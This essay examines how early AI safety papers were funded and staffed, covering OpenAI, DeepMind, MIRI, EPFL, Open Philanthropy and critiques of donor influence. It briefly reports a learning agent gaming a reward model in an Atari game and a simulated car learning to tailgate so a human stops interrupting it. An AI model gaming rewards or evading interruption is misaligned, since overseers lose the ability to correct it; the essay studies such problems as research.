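Salaries were probably the larger expense. The paper needed people who could get unstable deep reinforcement learning systems to work, and companies were competing hard for them. Amodei told Wiblin that laboratories like his had more computing power than universities and had been "winning the talent war", though he admitted he was a bit biased. He held safety researchers to the same machine learning standard as everyone else at OpenAI, and said people with strong machine learning skills were much harder to find than people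 who cared about safety.

A few students in Pieter Abbeel's group at Berkeley might have produced a similar paper with a little money for contractors. The group was very good at deep reinforcement learning, and Abbeel had helped develop the algorithm that trained the simulated robots. The laboratories' main advantage was that they already employed people who had the right skills and wanted to work on safety, and could let them spend months on a project with no obvious commercial use.

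### OpenAI's donors

In mid-2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff and no product to sell. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's main donors were Musk, Altman and Moskovitz, who gave through Good Ventures. He didn't feel able to say how large the budget was.

The $1 billion that donors committed in 2015 is a poor guide to how much OpenAI had received. Better figures for Musk's donations emerged after he sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying its original non-profit purpose. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of $38 million for his donations before he left its board in 2018. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026) also puts the total at about $38 million, starting in December 2015. The two reports cover the same trial, so they are not independent, but Musk had a strong reason to dispute a figure that was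 too low.

Musk had earlier given a much higher figure, writing on social media in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. His support included quarterly donations and the rent on an office building, which people may have valued or counted differently over the years. Bloomberg Government also describes the $1 billion as Musk's own pledge, but OpenAI's 2015 announcement presented it as the combined commitment of all its donors, so the shortfall was not his alone. His $38 million was less than 4% of the total.

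Musk lost the case when the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict in favour of OpenAI, as KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But his donations provided much of the money that kept OpenAI running while Amodei, Christiano and Brown were working on the paper.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. This was more than five times its grant to CHAI and nearly as much as Musk gave in total. It was a large sum for an organisation with 55 staff, equal to about $180,000 a year for each of them, although leading researchers probably cost a good deal more.

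The grant was for general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky gave the same explanation years later in an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*. He said the board seat, which was for a few years, let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage.

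Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties when it published the grant. Amodei and Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had also represented Open Philanthropy's interests on the review panel for the FLI competition two years earlier.

Open Philanthropy was giving money to the employer of two people whose technical advice it relied on, and an outsider can't tell how much its good opinion of OpenAI depended on them. These ties don't show that the grant was a favour. Anyone who wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety had good reason to seek a board seat in 2017, and Open Philanthropy might have done so without knowing anyone there. Publishing the ties let readers discount its judgment but didn't make that judgment more independent.

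The grant can't have contributed much to the paper. Christiano and colleagues released their preprint less than three months after Open Philanthropy made the award, and had probably started work before the award. Amodei had been at OpenAI since July 2016. Some of the money may have gone towards salaries in the final weeks or presenting the paper at NIPS that December, but OpenAI had other donors and could almost certainly have paid three researchers without it.

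### The collaboration, the authors and the method after 2017

OpenAI and DeepMind kept working together for a while, as they had promised. In an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said that follow-up work with OpenAI was under way and that he hoped the two laboratories would work more closely together. Later that year he, Legg and Amodei helped write another joint paper, which combined human preferences with demonstrations of how to play Atari games.

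After that, OpenAI and DeepMind seem to have developed the method separately. Leike, Martic and Legg, of DeepMind, wrote the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) without their earlier OpenAI co-authors. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote a 2020 paper on teaching language models to summarise text (listed in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, 2023) without any of the three from DeepMind.

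Leike's agenda dealt with tasks too difficult for people to judge. He gave the Future of Life Institute the example of an AI system that designs a computer chip. Nobody could tell whether the finished design was good by looking at it, but other AI systems could report on its speed or how hot it would get, and people could train those systems in the same way on easier questions. In 2019 this was still only an idea. Leike did not know how quickly errors would build up from one level to the next, and even the basic method had loopholes. In one Atari game, an agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around so the shot went the other way, because the reward model rewarded shots that looked about to hit.

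The closest tie between the laboratories after that was Leike's move from DeepMind to OpenAI, which happened in early 2021 according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Christiano explained that he had spent so long at OpenAI largely to get this sort of work started there, and that the team still existed under Leike. Christiano had by then moved to the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit.

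Amodei and Brown left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, which now competes with both laboratories. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Amodei mentioned the human-preferences research as part of the founders' shared history. Leike later joined Anthropic too. The paper was meant partly to bring OpenAI and DeepMind together, and half of its authors have since worked at Anthropic.

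The method later became a standard way to make language models helpful, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared written answers instead of the video clips used in the Atari experiment. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. The method's success led some people concerned about AI risk to ask whether the research had made the world less safe. Christiano defended the research in an essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the discussion of the essay, a critic argued that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and so had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

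Another contributor to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubted that the early safety work had made so much difference, reasoning that someone else would have developed the method anyway. The most likely candidate was John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher whose team, in this contributor's view, had built ChatGPT. This is plausible, since the basic approach was several years old by 2017 and Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning. But he had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and Christiano, so he is weak evidence that someone would have reached the same idea without them.

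## Authors without a leading laboratory or a safety centre

The groups behind the four best-known papers worked at well-known institutions, and most also had money from donors worried about AI. Two other groups had only one of these advantages. MIRI had money from such donors but no backing from a university or large company. A group at EPFL, a strong technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, had no known funding from AI safety donors.

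### MIRI's money and research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote about the risks of AI and helped run the Singularity Summit, a conference. In 2013 it changed its name and made technical research its main work, according to Open Philanthropy.

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, more than Open Philanthropy's first grant gave CHAI in an average year, so it was not poor by the standards of this small field. The comparison slightly overstates MIRI's resources, because MIRI had to pay its own researchers while Berkeley already paid its professors. Most of MIRI's money came from private donors, though it also had a grant from FLI.

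MIRI called its main research programme agent foundations. Its researchers studied how idealised agents should reason about mathematics they have no time to work out, or about programs as complicated as themselves.

### The grain of truth problem

Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly, and each has a list of strategies the other might be using. Each player assigns a probability to every strategy on the list, updates these probabilities after each round, and plays the best reply. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if the other player's real strategy is on the list. The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that when this is true of both players, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by switching strategy.

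In a two-player game, each player is choosing a best reply to the other, but the best reply to a list of strategies is often not on the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect, as an example. It starts with strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these has the same form, so here it is on the list.

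Adding one more strategy can spoil this. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat gets 7.5 by always cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting, and about 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection. The alternating strategy is not on the list, and adding it can change the best replies again.

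Leike and colleagues avoided this loop with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, is more likely to output 1 than 0. If a program queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite, any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so 1 and 0 are equally likely and the rules allow either answer.

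Players with access to such an oracle can predict each other even though each prediction depends on the other. Leike and colleagues used it to define a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could carry out and the best replies to beliefs about that class. Nobody could run the oracle exactly, but a program could produce a series of approximations that get closer to its answers, with no way to tell how close they are.

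They also considered players who do not know the rules of the game. Such a player may wrongly believe that an action is disastrous, never try it, and so never find out. Thompson sampling avoids this by having the player pick one theory at random, in proportion to its probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter had proved in a prize-winning paper that this works for a single agent.

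*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* appeared at UAI in 2016, alongside *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Taylor and Fallenstein list MIRI as their affiliation, while Leike, the first author, lists the Australian National University. The paper therefore shows that referees at a mainstream AI conference would accept work by MIRI staff, but it isn't a clean test of how they treated outsiders. It lists no funder, so MIRI's general funds or its FLI grant presumably paid for Taylor's and Fallenstein's time.

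The referees do not seem to have been especially hard on the paper. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first solution to the problem, but add that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version. The earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and play their best replies. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so they were correcting their own work.

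### Logical induction

MIRI's work on logical induction is a better test, because all five authors list MIRI as their only affiliation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues ask how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to check them.

Ordinary probability theory can't handle uncertainty about the result of a calculation that someone hasn't done. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But it is more sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation to give it a probability of 10%.

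Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% means a price of 10 cents. Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for each of 1,000 distant digits of π. A trader who sells it one share for each digit takes in $150. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader pays out only about $100, keeps about $50, and can do the same with the next 1,000 digits.

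Very roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. The price in the example must therefore move towards 10 cents. The same argument applies to any other pattern in mathematics that a fast program could find, because a trader could keep profiting until the prices reflected it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition. They collected twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner, such as not being certain of anything without proof. They designed their method to have just two of these, that a computer could run it and that traders could not exploit it, and the other ten followed. But the program is extremely slow, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

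Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. It is a shortened version, without the proofs, of a paper of more than 120 pages, which was far too long for a conference. Researchers with no university post could evidently publish at TARK. But TARK is small and specialised, and also attracts philosophers and economists, so we can't infer how referees at NIPS would have treated the same paper.

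### Open Philanthropy's assessment

In 2016, before MIRI had written up logical induction, Open Philanthropy organised its own review of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might add.

Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) review each of the four results that existed as papers or drafts. It also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and kept all their names private. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result, logical induction, confidential for the time being, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand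 how MIRI's research programme would make advanced AI safer.

Most reviewers thought MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The main exception was a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks mathematical proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. A conference on theorem proving had already published it, so MIRI could also pass peer review in a technical field outside mainstream AI.

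The advisers also doubted that the research programme would do much for safety, and agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He had also worked with MIRI, which makes his opinion better informed but less independent. Open Philanthropy had avoided MIRI's older papers partly because he might have contributed to them.

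Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because it might have misjudged the research, and partly because MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values since at least 2001. Some of the money was to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

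MIRI (2016) replied that the reviews were generally negative and the criticisms mostly reasonable. It had predicted most of these criticisms, though without much confidence. But it pointed out that logical induction had come directly out of two of the papers that reviewers had considered unimportant. MIRI suggested that if the reviewers could not see where those papers were leading, either it had explained them badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

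A year later, Open Philanthropy partly accepted MIRI's view and raised its support from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million, with a grant of $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It did so largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher, working outside any conference, had written a very positive review of logical induction. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the field. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance.

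Neither grant can have paid for the original research in these papers. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the first grant to August 2016. By then UAI had accepted the grain-of-truth paper, and MIRI had presented logical induction to its reviewers. MIRI could have used the money to write up logical induction and prepare the TARK version.

### Why MIRI had so few main-track papers

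*Corrigibility*, MIRI's best-known paper on machines that accept shutdown, appeared in 2015 at the workshop on AI and ethics, not in a main track. It is unclear how many other MIRI papers got no further than a workshop. Without a record of MIRI's submissions, we can't tell directly whether main-track referees rejected its papers or whether it rarely submitted any.

MIRI may have been at a disadvantage. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI often communicated in odd and undiplomatic ways, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject. A referee who recognised MIRI's work might have held this against it. MIRI's researchers also had fewer colleagues who could show them how to write for a machine learning audience. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that a graduate student with a supervisor would have been substantially more productive.

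MIRI had been doing full-time technical research only since 2013, with a small staff, on problems that often belonged to no academic subfield. Taylor, a recent recruit, was its only researcher with much practical experience of machine learning. The two papers on reflective oracles that the grain-of-truth result built on appeared in specialist proceedings in 2015. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research programme, closer to machine learning and probably better suited to NIPS, but had done very little work on it by the time of the review.

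MIRI's choice of problems probably explains more than prejudice does. Open Philanthropy's reviewers mainly objected that the results were unimportant, and conference referees would probably have objected for the same reason wherever the authors worked. But MIRI's position outside academia may also have affected its choice of problems. Unlike doctoral students, who need conference papers to get jobs, MIRI's researchers already had jobs, and its donors did not insist on such papers, so it had less reason to choose problems that referees would like.

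### Safe interruptibility for several agents

In 2017 NIPS accepted *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer of EPFL. They studied what happens to Orseau and Armstrong's idea of safe interruptibility when several agents learn at the same time.

In their example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road where the second can't overtake the first. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the vehicle in front. Adam, in the first car, often takes over and brakes, but not when the car behind is so close that he fears a collision. The second car therefore learns to follow too closely, because this stops Adam from braking and both cars arrive sooner. If it then snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake. Making each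 car safely interruptible on its own would not help, because the second car has learned from interruptions to the first.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires an agent to learn the best policy. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and their policies may never converge. The EPFL group therefore requires only that interruptions leave each step of learning unchanged. Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of any particular new estimate must not depend on θ, the chance that an agent obeys an interruption. The agents must also keep trying every action in every state.

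Q-learning meets this condition if every agent can see what all the others do. It fails if agents see only their own actions, as a small game shows. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. An operator keeps trying to make A choose 0 and B choose 1. Suppose that B currently prefers 1, but with probability ε it picks at random instead. When A chooses 0, the chance of a match is

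(ε/2) × (1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, this is 10% if the operator never interferes and 1% if B obeys 90% of the time. A learns that choosing 0 rarely earns anything, but it cannot detect that the operator is the reason.

The EPFL group's solution is to tell every agent when any of them has obeyed an interruption, and have them all ignore that step when they learn. Deleting data can mislead a learner, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned, so the group assumes that an interruption depends on the situation before the step and not on how the step turns out. Under that assumption, the remaining data still accurately show what each action leads to.

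As in the original paper, θ has to rise slowly, and 1 − 1/log t is again one schedule that works. If an operator tried to stop ten such agents at once after a million steps, all ten would obey only about 47% of the time. The group chose its schedules for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expects real systems could improve faster.

The published version credits two public funders, the European Research Council (ERC) and the Swiss National Science Foundation. The April 2017 preprint names no funder. It also lists all four authors at EPFL, whereas the published paper lists Hendrikx at École Polytechnique in France.

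EPFL's *Guerraoui Rachid, Adversary-Oriented Computing* (2013) announced the ERC grant three years before Orseau and Armstrong published their definition, so the ERC did not award it with this paper in mind. The grant was worth €2.14 million, according to EPFL's *Rachid Guerraoui receives ERC Proof of Concept Grant*, and paid for a five-year project on distributed computing, in which many machines work together. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a plan to write separate pieces of a program for different "adversaries", meaning the conditions a system might have to cope with.

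Safe interruptibility fits this plan because researchers in distributed computing often design systems to keep working even if some parts behave as badly as possible, and the EPFL group treats a careless or malicious operator the same way. The ERC seems to have given an established professor enough freedom to pursue a new problem. The purpose of the Swiss grant is less clear.

The NIPS referees liked the problem more than the scope of the results. One called the paper well motivated and original, but thought a step in one proof was missing a condition. Another found the theory interesting but the setting very limited, with no experiments and only small problems in which an agent can keep its estimates in a table. The third, who admitted to not being an expert, wanted the paper published because it tackled an important problem. They had an ordinary reason to care about the subject, self-driving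 cars, and none of them mentioned a catastrophe.

EPFL's announcement, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, made broader claims than the paper. In it, Maurer said that the method would work however complicated the AI system was, and that "we could use it with the Terminator". The proofs cover only systems with a finite number of states, and the paper leaves neural networks to future work. The paper begins with a complaint that newspapers had misled readers about Google's "big red button".

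By 2017, researchers could get a paper on AI safety into NIPS without a safety centre or a donor who cared about the subject. The EPFL group still had backing, since Guerraoui was a senior professor with a large grant at a well-known university. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong, the group could also present its paper as an extension of a published definition. Two of the three referees described it that way, and one wrote that the earlier paper had "opened many avenues of research". DeepMind and FHI had helped to pay for that earlier work, so they had indirectly helped researchers they did not fund.

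## Shared people, shared funders and independence

Apart from the EPFL group, the people who wrote the early AI safety papers had many of the same donors, advisers and colleagues. Critics see a small circle that decided what the field would study. But so few people were interested in the field in 2015 that almost any funder would have ended up dealing with the same people.

### Who paid for each paper

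The last column of the table leaves out money that arrived too late to pay for much of the research.

| Paper | Who employed the authors | Funders the paper names | Funding that preceded most of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind (Orseau), Oxford (Armstrong) | None, but it thanks Alexander Tamas | DeepMind; probably the Tamas fellowship |
| *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* | Oxford (Evans), Stanford (Stuhlmüller, Goodman) | FLI, US Office of Naval Research, DARPA | DARPA; probably the Amlin fellowship |
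| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Berkeley; OpenAI also for Abbeel | FLI, CHAI, DARPA, Berkeley Deep Drive, NSF | FLI, DARPA, NSF fellowship |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | MIRI (Taylor, Fallenstein), Australian National University (Leike) | None | MIRI's private donors; perhaps FLI |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Berkeley; OpenAI also for Abbeel | CHAI, Open Philanthropy, FLI, Berkeley Deep Drive, NSF | FLI, NSF fellowship |
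| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | OpenAI (three authors), DeepMind (three authors) | None outside the two laboratories | Alphabet; OpenAI's donors |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | Berkeley; OpenAI also for Abbeel | CHAI, Open Philanthropy, FLI, US Air Force, NSF | Open Philanthropy through CHAI, FLI, NSF fellowship |
| *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | EPFL | European Research Council, Swiss National Science Foundation | European Research Council |

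DeepMind and OpenAI paid their own researchers, and a private donor's fellowship probably covered much of Armstrong's time. The Berkeley group had the widest mix of funders. All four papers that credit FLI also credit a US government agency, and three of them credit a military agency. So no paper in the table names only donors who were worried about AI, unless we count the thanks to Tamas.

The private money was more concentrated than the acknowledgments show. Musk gave most of the money for FLI's competition and was one of OpenAI's main donors, so he probably helped fund at least five of the eight papers, though none of them names him. Only two papers name Open Philanthropy, but by the end of March 2017 it had given to FLI's competition, CHAI, MIRI, FHI and OpenAI. DeepMind was then the only organisation in the table that had its own AI safety researchers but no funding from Open Philanthropy.

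Most of Open Philanthropy's money came too late to affect the first papers. Before August 2016, its only known contribution to this work was about a sixth of the money for FLI's competition. Some of the public money may also have come too late. The number of the NSF Career Award listed in *The Off-Switch Game* begins with 16, which normally indicates the year of the application, so the award may well have started only after the November 2016 preprint.

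### People with more than one role

At least eleven people connected with these papers or their funders held more than one role:

- Elon Musk paid for most of FLI's competition and co-chaired OpenAI.
- Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and sat on FLI's review panel before he joined OpenAI and co-wrote the human-preferences paper.
- Paul Christiano won an FLI grant, advised Open Philanthropy, worked with MIRI on reflective oracles, and was first author of the human-preferences paper at OpenAI.
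- Daniel Dewey was a Tamas fellow at FHI and helped FLI run its competition before he became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.
- Jacob Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy and organised a workshop that the FLI competition supported.
- Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board.
- Stuart Russell won an FLI grant, led CHAI, co-wrote the Berkeley papers, and influenced the wording of an NSF call for proposals.
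- Pieter Abbeel was a Berkeley professor, a co-investigator at CHAI, and first an adviser to OpenAI and then a researcher there.
- Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI and was a research associate of MIRI.
- Jan Leike wrote a paper with MIRI staff, worked briefly at FHI, and co-wrote the human-preferences paper at DeepMind.
- Viktoriya Krakovna co-founded FLI and joined DeepMind's safety group.

Many of these overlaps are unsurprising in a new field. Leike changed jobs, and Abbeel, like many AI professors, also worked for a laboratory outside the university.

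An overlap matters more when the person involved helps decide who gets money. Open Philanthropy said that some applicants to FLI's competition were concerned about who sat on the review panel. Its staff passed the concern on to FLI. The two funders also backed some of the same organisations. FLI's competition supported the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, and a summer programme it ran. Open Philanthropy later gave each a separate grant.

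Two of the advisers on Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, Amodei and Christiano, were working on safety methods for deep learning, so they were judging a rival approach. But the outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed too, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the result.

Some ties are older than any of the papers. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Their chapter gets a few dates wrong (it puts FHI's founding in 2003, two years early), but they take this story from a published history of the field. If the story is right, even DeepMind got some of its first money through MIRI's founder and lead donor.

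### The case against the donors

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how people concerned about AI safety built a community and keep it going. They analyse four of its activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

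Ahmed and colleagues open with the example of a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, and takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks of AI. The student then discovers that the same community is influencing industry, universities and governments. Ahmed and colleagues argue that large donations helped the community expand.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, uses this study to warn that members of a close group that relies heavily on trust and reputation may all come to think alike. As a remedy, it proposes requiring researchers to share their work publicly so that outsiders can check it.

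Ahmed and colleagues describe the community as it was later, when it had much more money than in 2016. One of their main examples is the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022 and which closed when his company went bankrupt. Some of the same habits already existed in 2016, when LessWrong readers argued about *Safely Interruptible Agents* with one of its authors. But a description of how the community works isn't enough to establish whether donors changed what its members studied. We would have to compare researchers who took the money with similar ones who didn't, or the same researchers before and after they took it.

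Russell, Armstrong and Evans had all worked on closely related problems before these donors supported them, so the donors seem to have picked people who were already doing the kind of work they wanted to fund.

Funders can still change a field by choosing whom to support, because those people can hire and train others. Open Philanthropy funded a centre for Russell and gave MIRI about a third of the yearly sum it had considered. Campos and Schiff describe a wider shift of this kind in which, from 2015, influence moved from MIRI and its academic allies to people who expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems more tractable. They name Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky as representing this outlook. All three worked for or advised Open Philanthropy, so on this account the critics are right that a few people had a great deal of influence.

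Campos and Schiff also warn that the movement's friendships with AI companies may make its funders reluctant to support anything those companies would find too hostile. They borrow a comparison with environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) cites the same funding networks and argues that the field's focus on catastrophe leads it to neglect harms such as anti-Black discrimination. Much of the argument concerns the field's intellectual history, including a claimed connection with eugenics, and it does not show that a particular grant changed anyone's research. But it is fair to ask whose wishes the machines in the early papers were meant to follow. In their first paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot serve one human, and mention a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. *The Off-Switch Game*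 also leaves adding a second human to future work.

Starting with one person is a normal simplification, and the group chose it before the CHAI grant. But a robot that serves one person perfectly could do a lot of harm to everyone else, and none of the Berkeley papers in the table addresses that problem.

Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue more broadly that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. The first AI safety papers don't fit this claim well. Musk was a wealthy industrialist who wanted this research to succeed, yet Hadfield-Menell recalled that some of the ideas behind his first paper could not have got past referees in 2015. At that point, referees' tastes seem to have limited authors more than donors' tastes did.

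### Company money in universities

Donors who fear AI at least have no product to protect, whereas companies do. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the way technology firms fund academics with the way the tobacco industry did. By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people in charge, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Checking each paper would not have revealed the bias, because it lay in the choice of questions.

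Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to find out how many had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google and OpenAI. Of these professors, 77 had, 72 had not, and 118 did not publish enough information to tell. The 77 make up 52% of the professors whose funding could be established, but the share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Berkeley had the lowest share, at 40% (18 out of 45).

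Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the share was 58% (19 of 33), and Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that the companies can influence what they work on. But their figures give the same share for all AI professors (48 of 83). The companies were paying for AI research in general and don't seem to have singled out ethics, whereas the tobacco industry took a special interest in research on smoking.

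The survey also counts one small award the same as years of support, and it covers only elite universities. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether professors with company money reach different conclusions from those without it. They say they can't prove any intention to influence academics, but they think money can influence academics without it, because people who need money will adjust their proposals to suit whoever has it.

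Their most direct evidence is leaked documents showing that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required researchers on some topics to consult its policy and public relations teams. This suggests that employees are more exposed to pressure than professors with a company grant, which would make the independence of the DeepMind and OpenAI papers the main concern.

Those papers show little sign of such pressure. DeepMind and OpenAI both publicised failures of the human-preferences method, and OpenAI had no product to defend in 2017. However, we can judge only what they chose to publish. The research was also convenient for a company to support, since a machine that does what people want is a better product. None of the papers in the table discusses whether anyone should build very capable AI at all. A technical conference would have been an odd place to raise that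 question, but the tobacco comparison is a reason to look for questions of that kind.

### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that hardly anyone else would fund this work. Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason for its grant to CHAI, and FLI had looked for projects that the NSF would probably turn down.

Defenders of the early research can also point out that public agencies helped pay for it. This seems to conflict with the claim that nobody else would, but the agencies were probably funding people, such as Hadfield-Menell, and broad programmes. Public money could therefore support a paper on AI safety, but funding a whole centre for the subject that way would have been much harder.

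Public funders also had some connection to the circle. By 2017 Open Philanthropy thought that academics such as Russell could influence calls for proposals from the NSF and DARPA more than it had expected. It also suspected, without specific evidence, that the publicity around FLI's competition was linked to a new DARPA programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions.

Open Philanthropy was open about its ties, including those to Dewey and Steinhardt. This would not satisfy Abdalla and Abdalla, who cite the view that disclosing a conflict of interest does not resolve it, and that the remedy is "sequestration", ending or severely limiting the relationship. In 2015, sequestration would have excluded many of the people who understood the subject best. Consulting outsiders, as Open Philanthropy did when it reviewed MIRI, was more practical, though outsiders may understand a new subject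 less well.

The donors did not choose the conference referees, so peer review gave real protection against bad mathematics and weak experiments. Colleagues made a similar point to Abdalla and Abdalla, who replied that researchers in medicine and public health also have peer review and do not treat it as a solution to tobacco money. They are right that refereeing has limits, because referees can reject a paper with a faulty proof but cannot make up for research that was never funded.

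Some people who worry about AI make almost the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped it to succeed and so sped up AI. Campos and Schiff summarise this long-running dispute. Others answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner. This seems likely, given how many rich supporters OpenAI had. But if OpenAI could easily have replaced the grant, Open Philanthropy can't have had much influence over it apart from the board seat.

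### Who pays now

The main donor has grown much larger as AI safety has become popular. If the early concentration came only from a lack of interest, that popularity should have eased it. Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the field's main grantmaker and put its total grants at $330 million by 2023. In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a single call for technical safety research, roughly six times what FLI awarded in its whole competition. There seems to be no reliable public figure for Open Philanthropy's share of all funding today, so it is hard to say whether the field depends on it more or less than in 2016.

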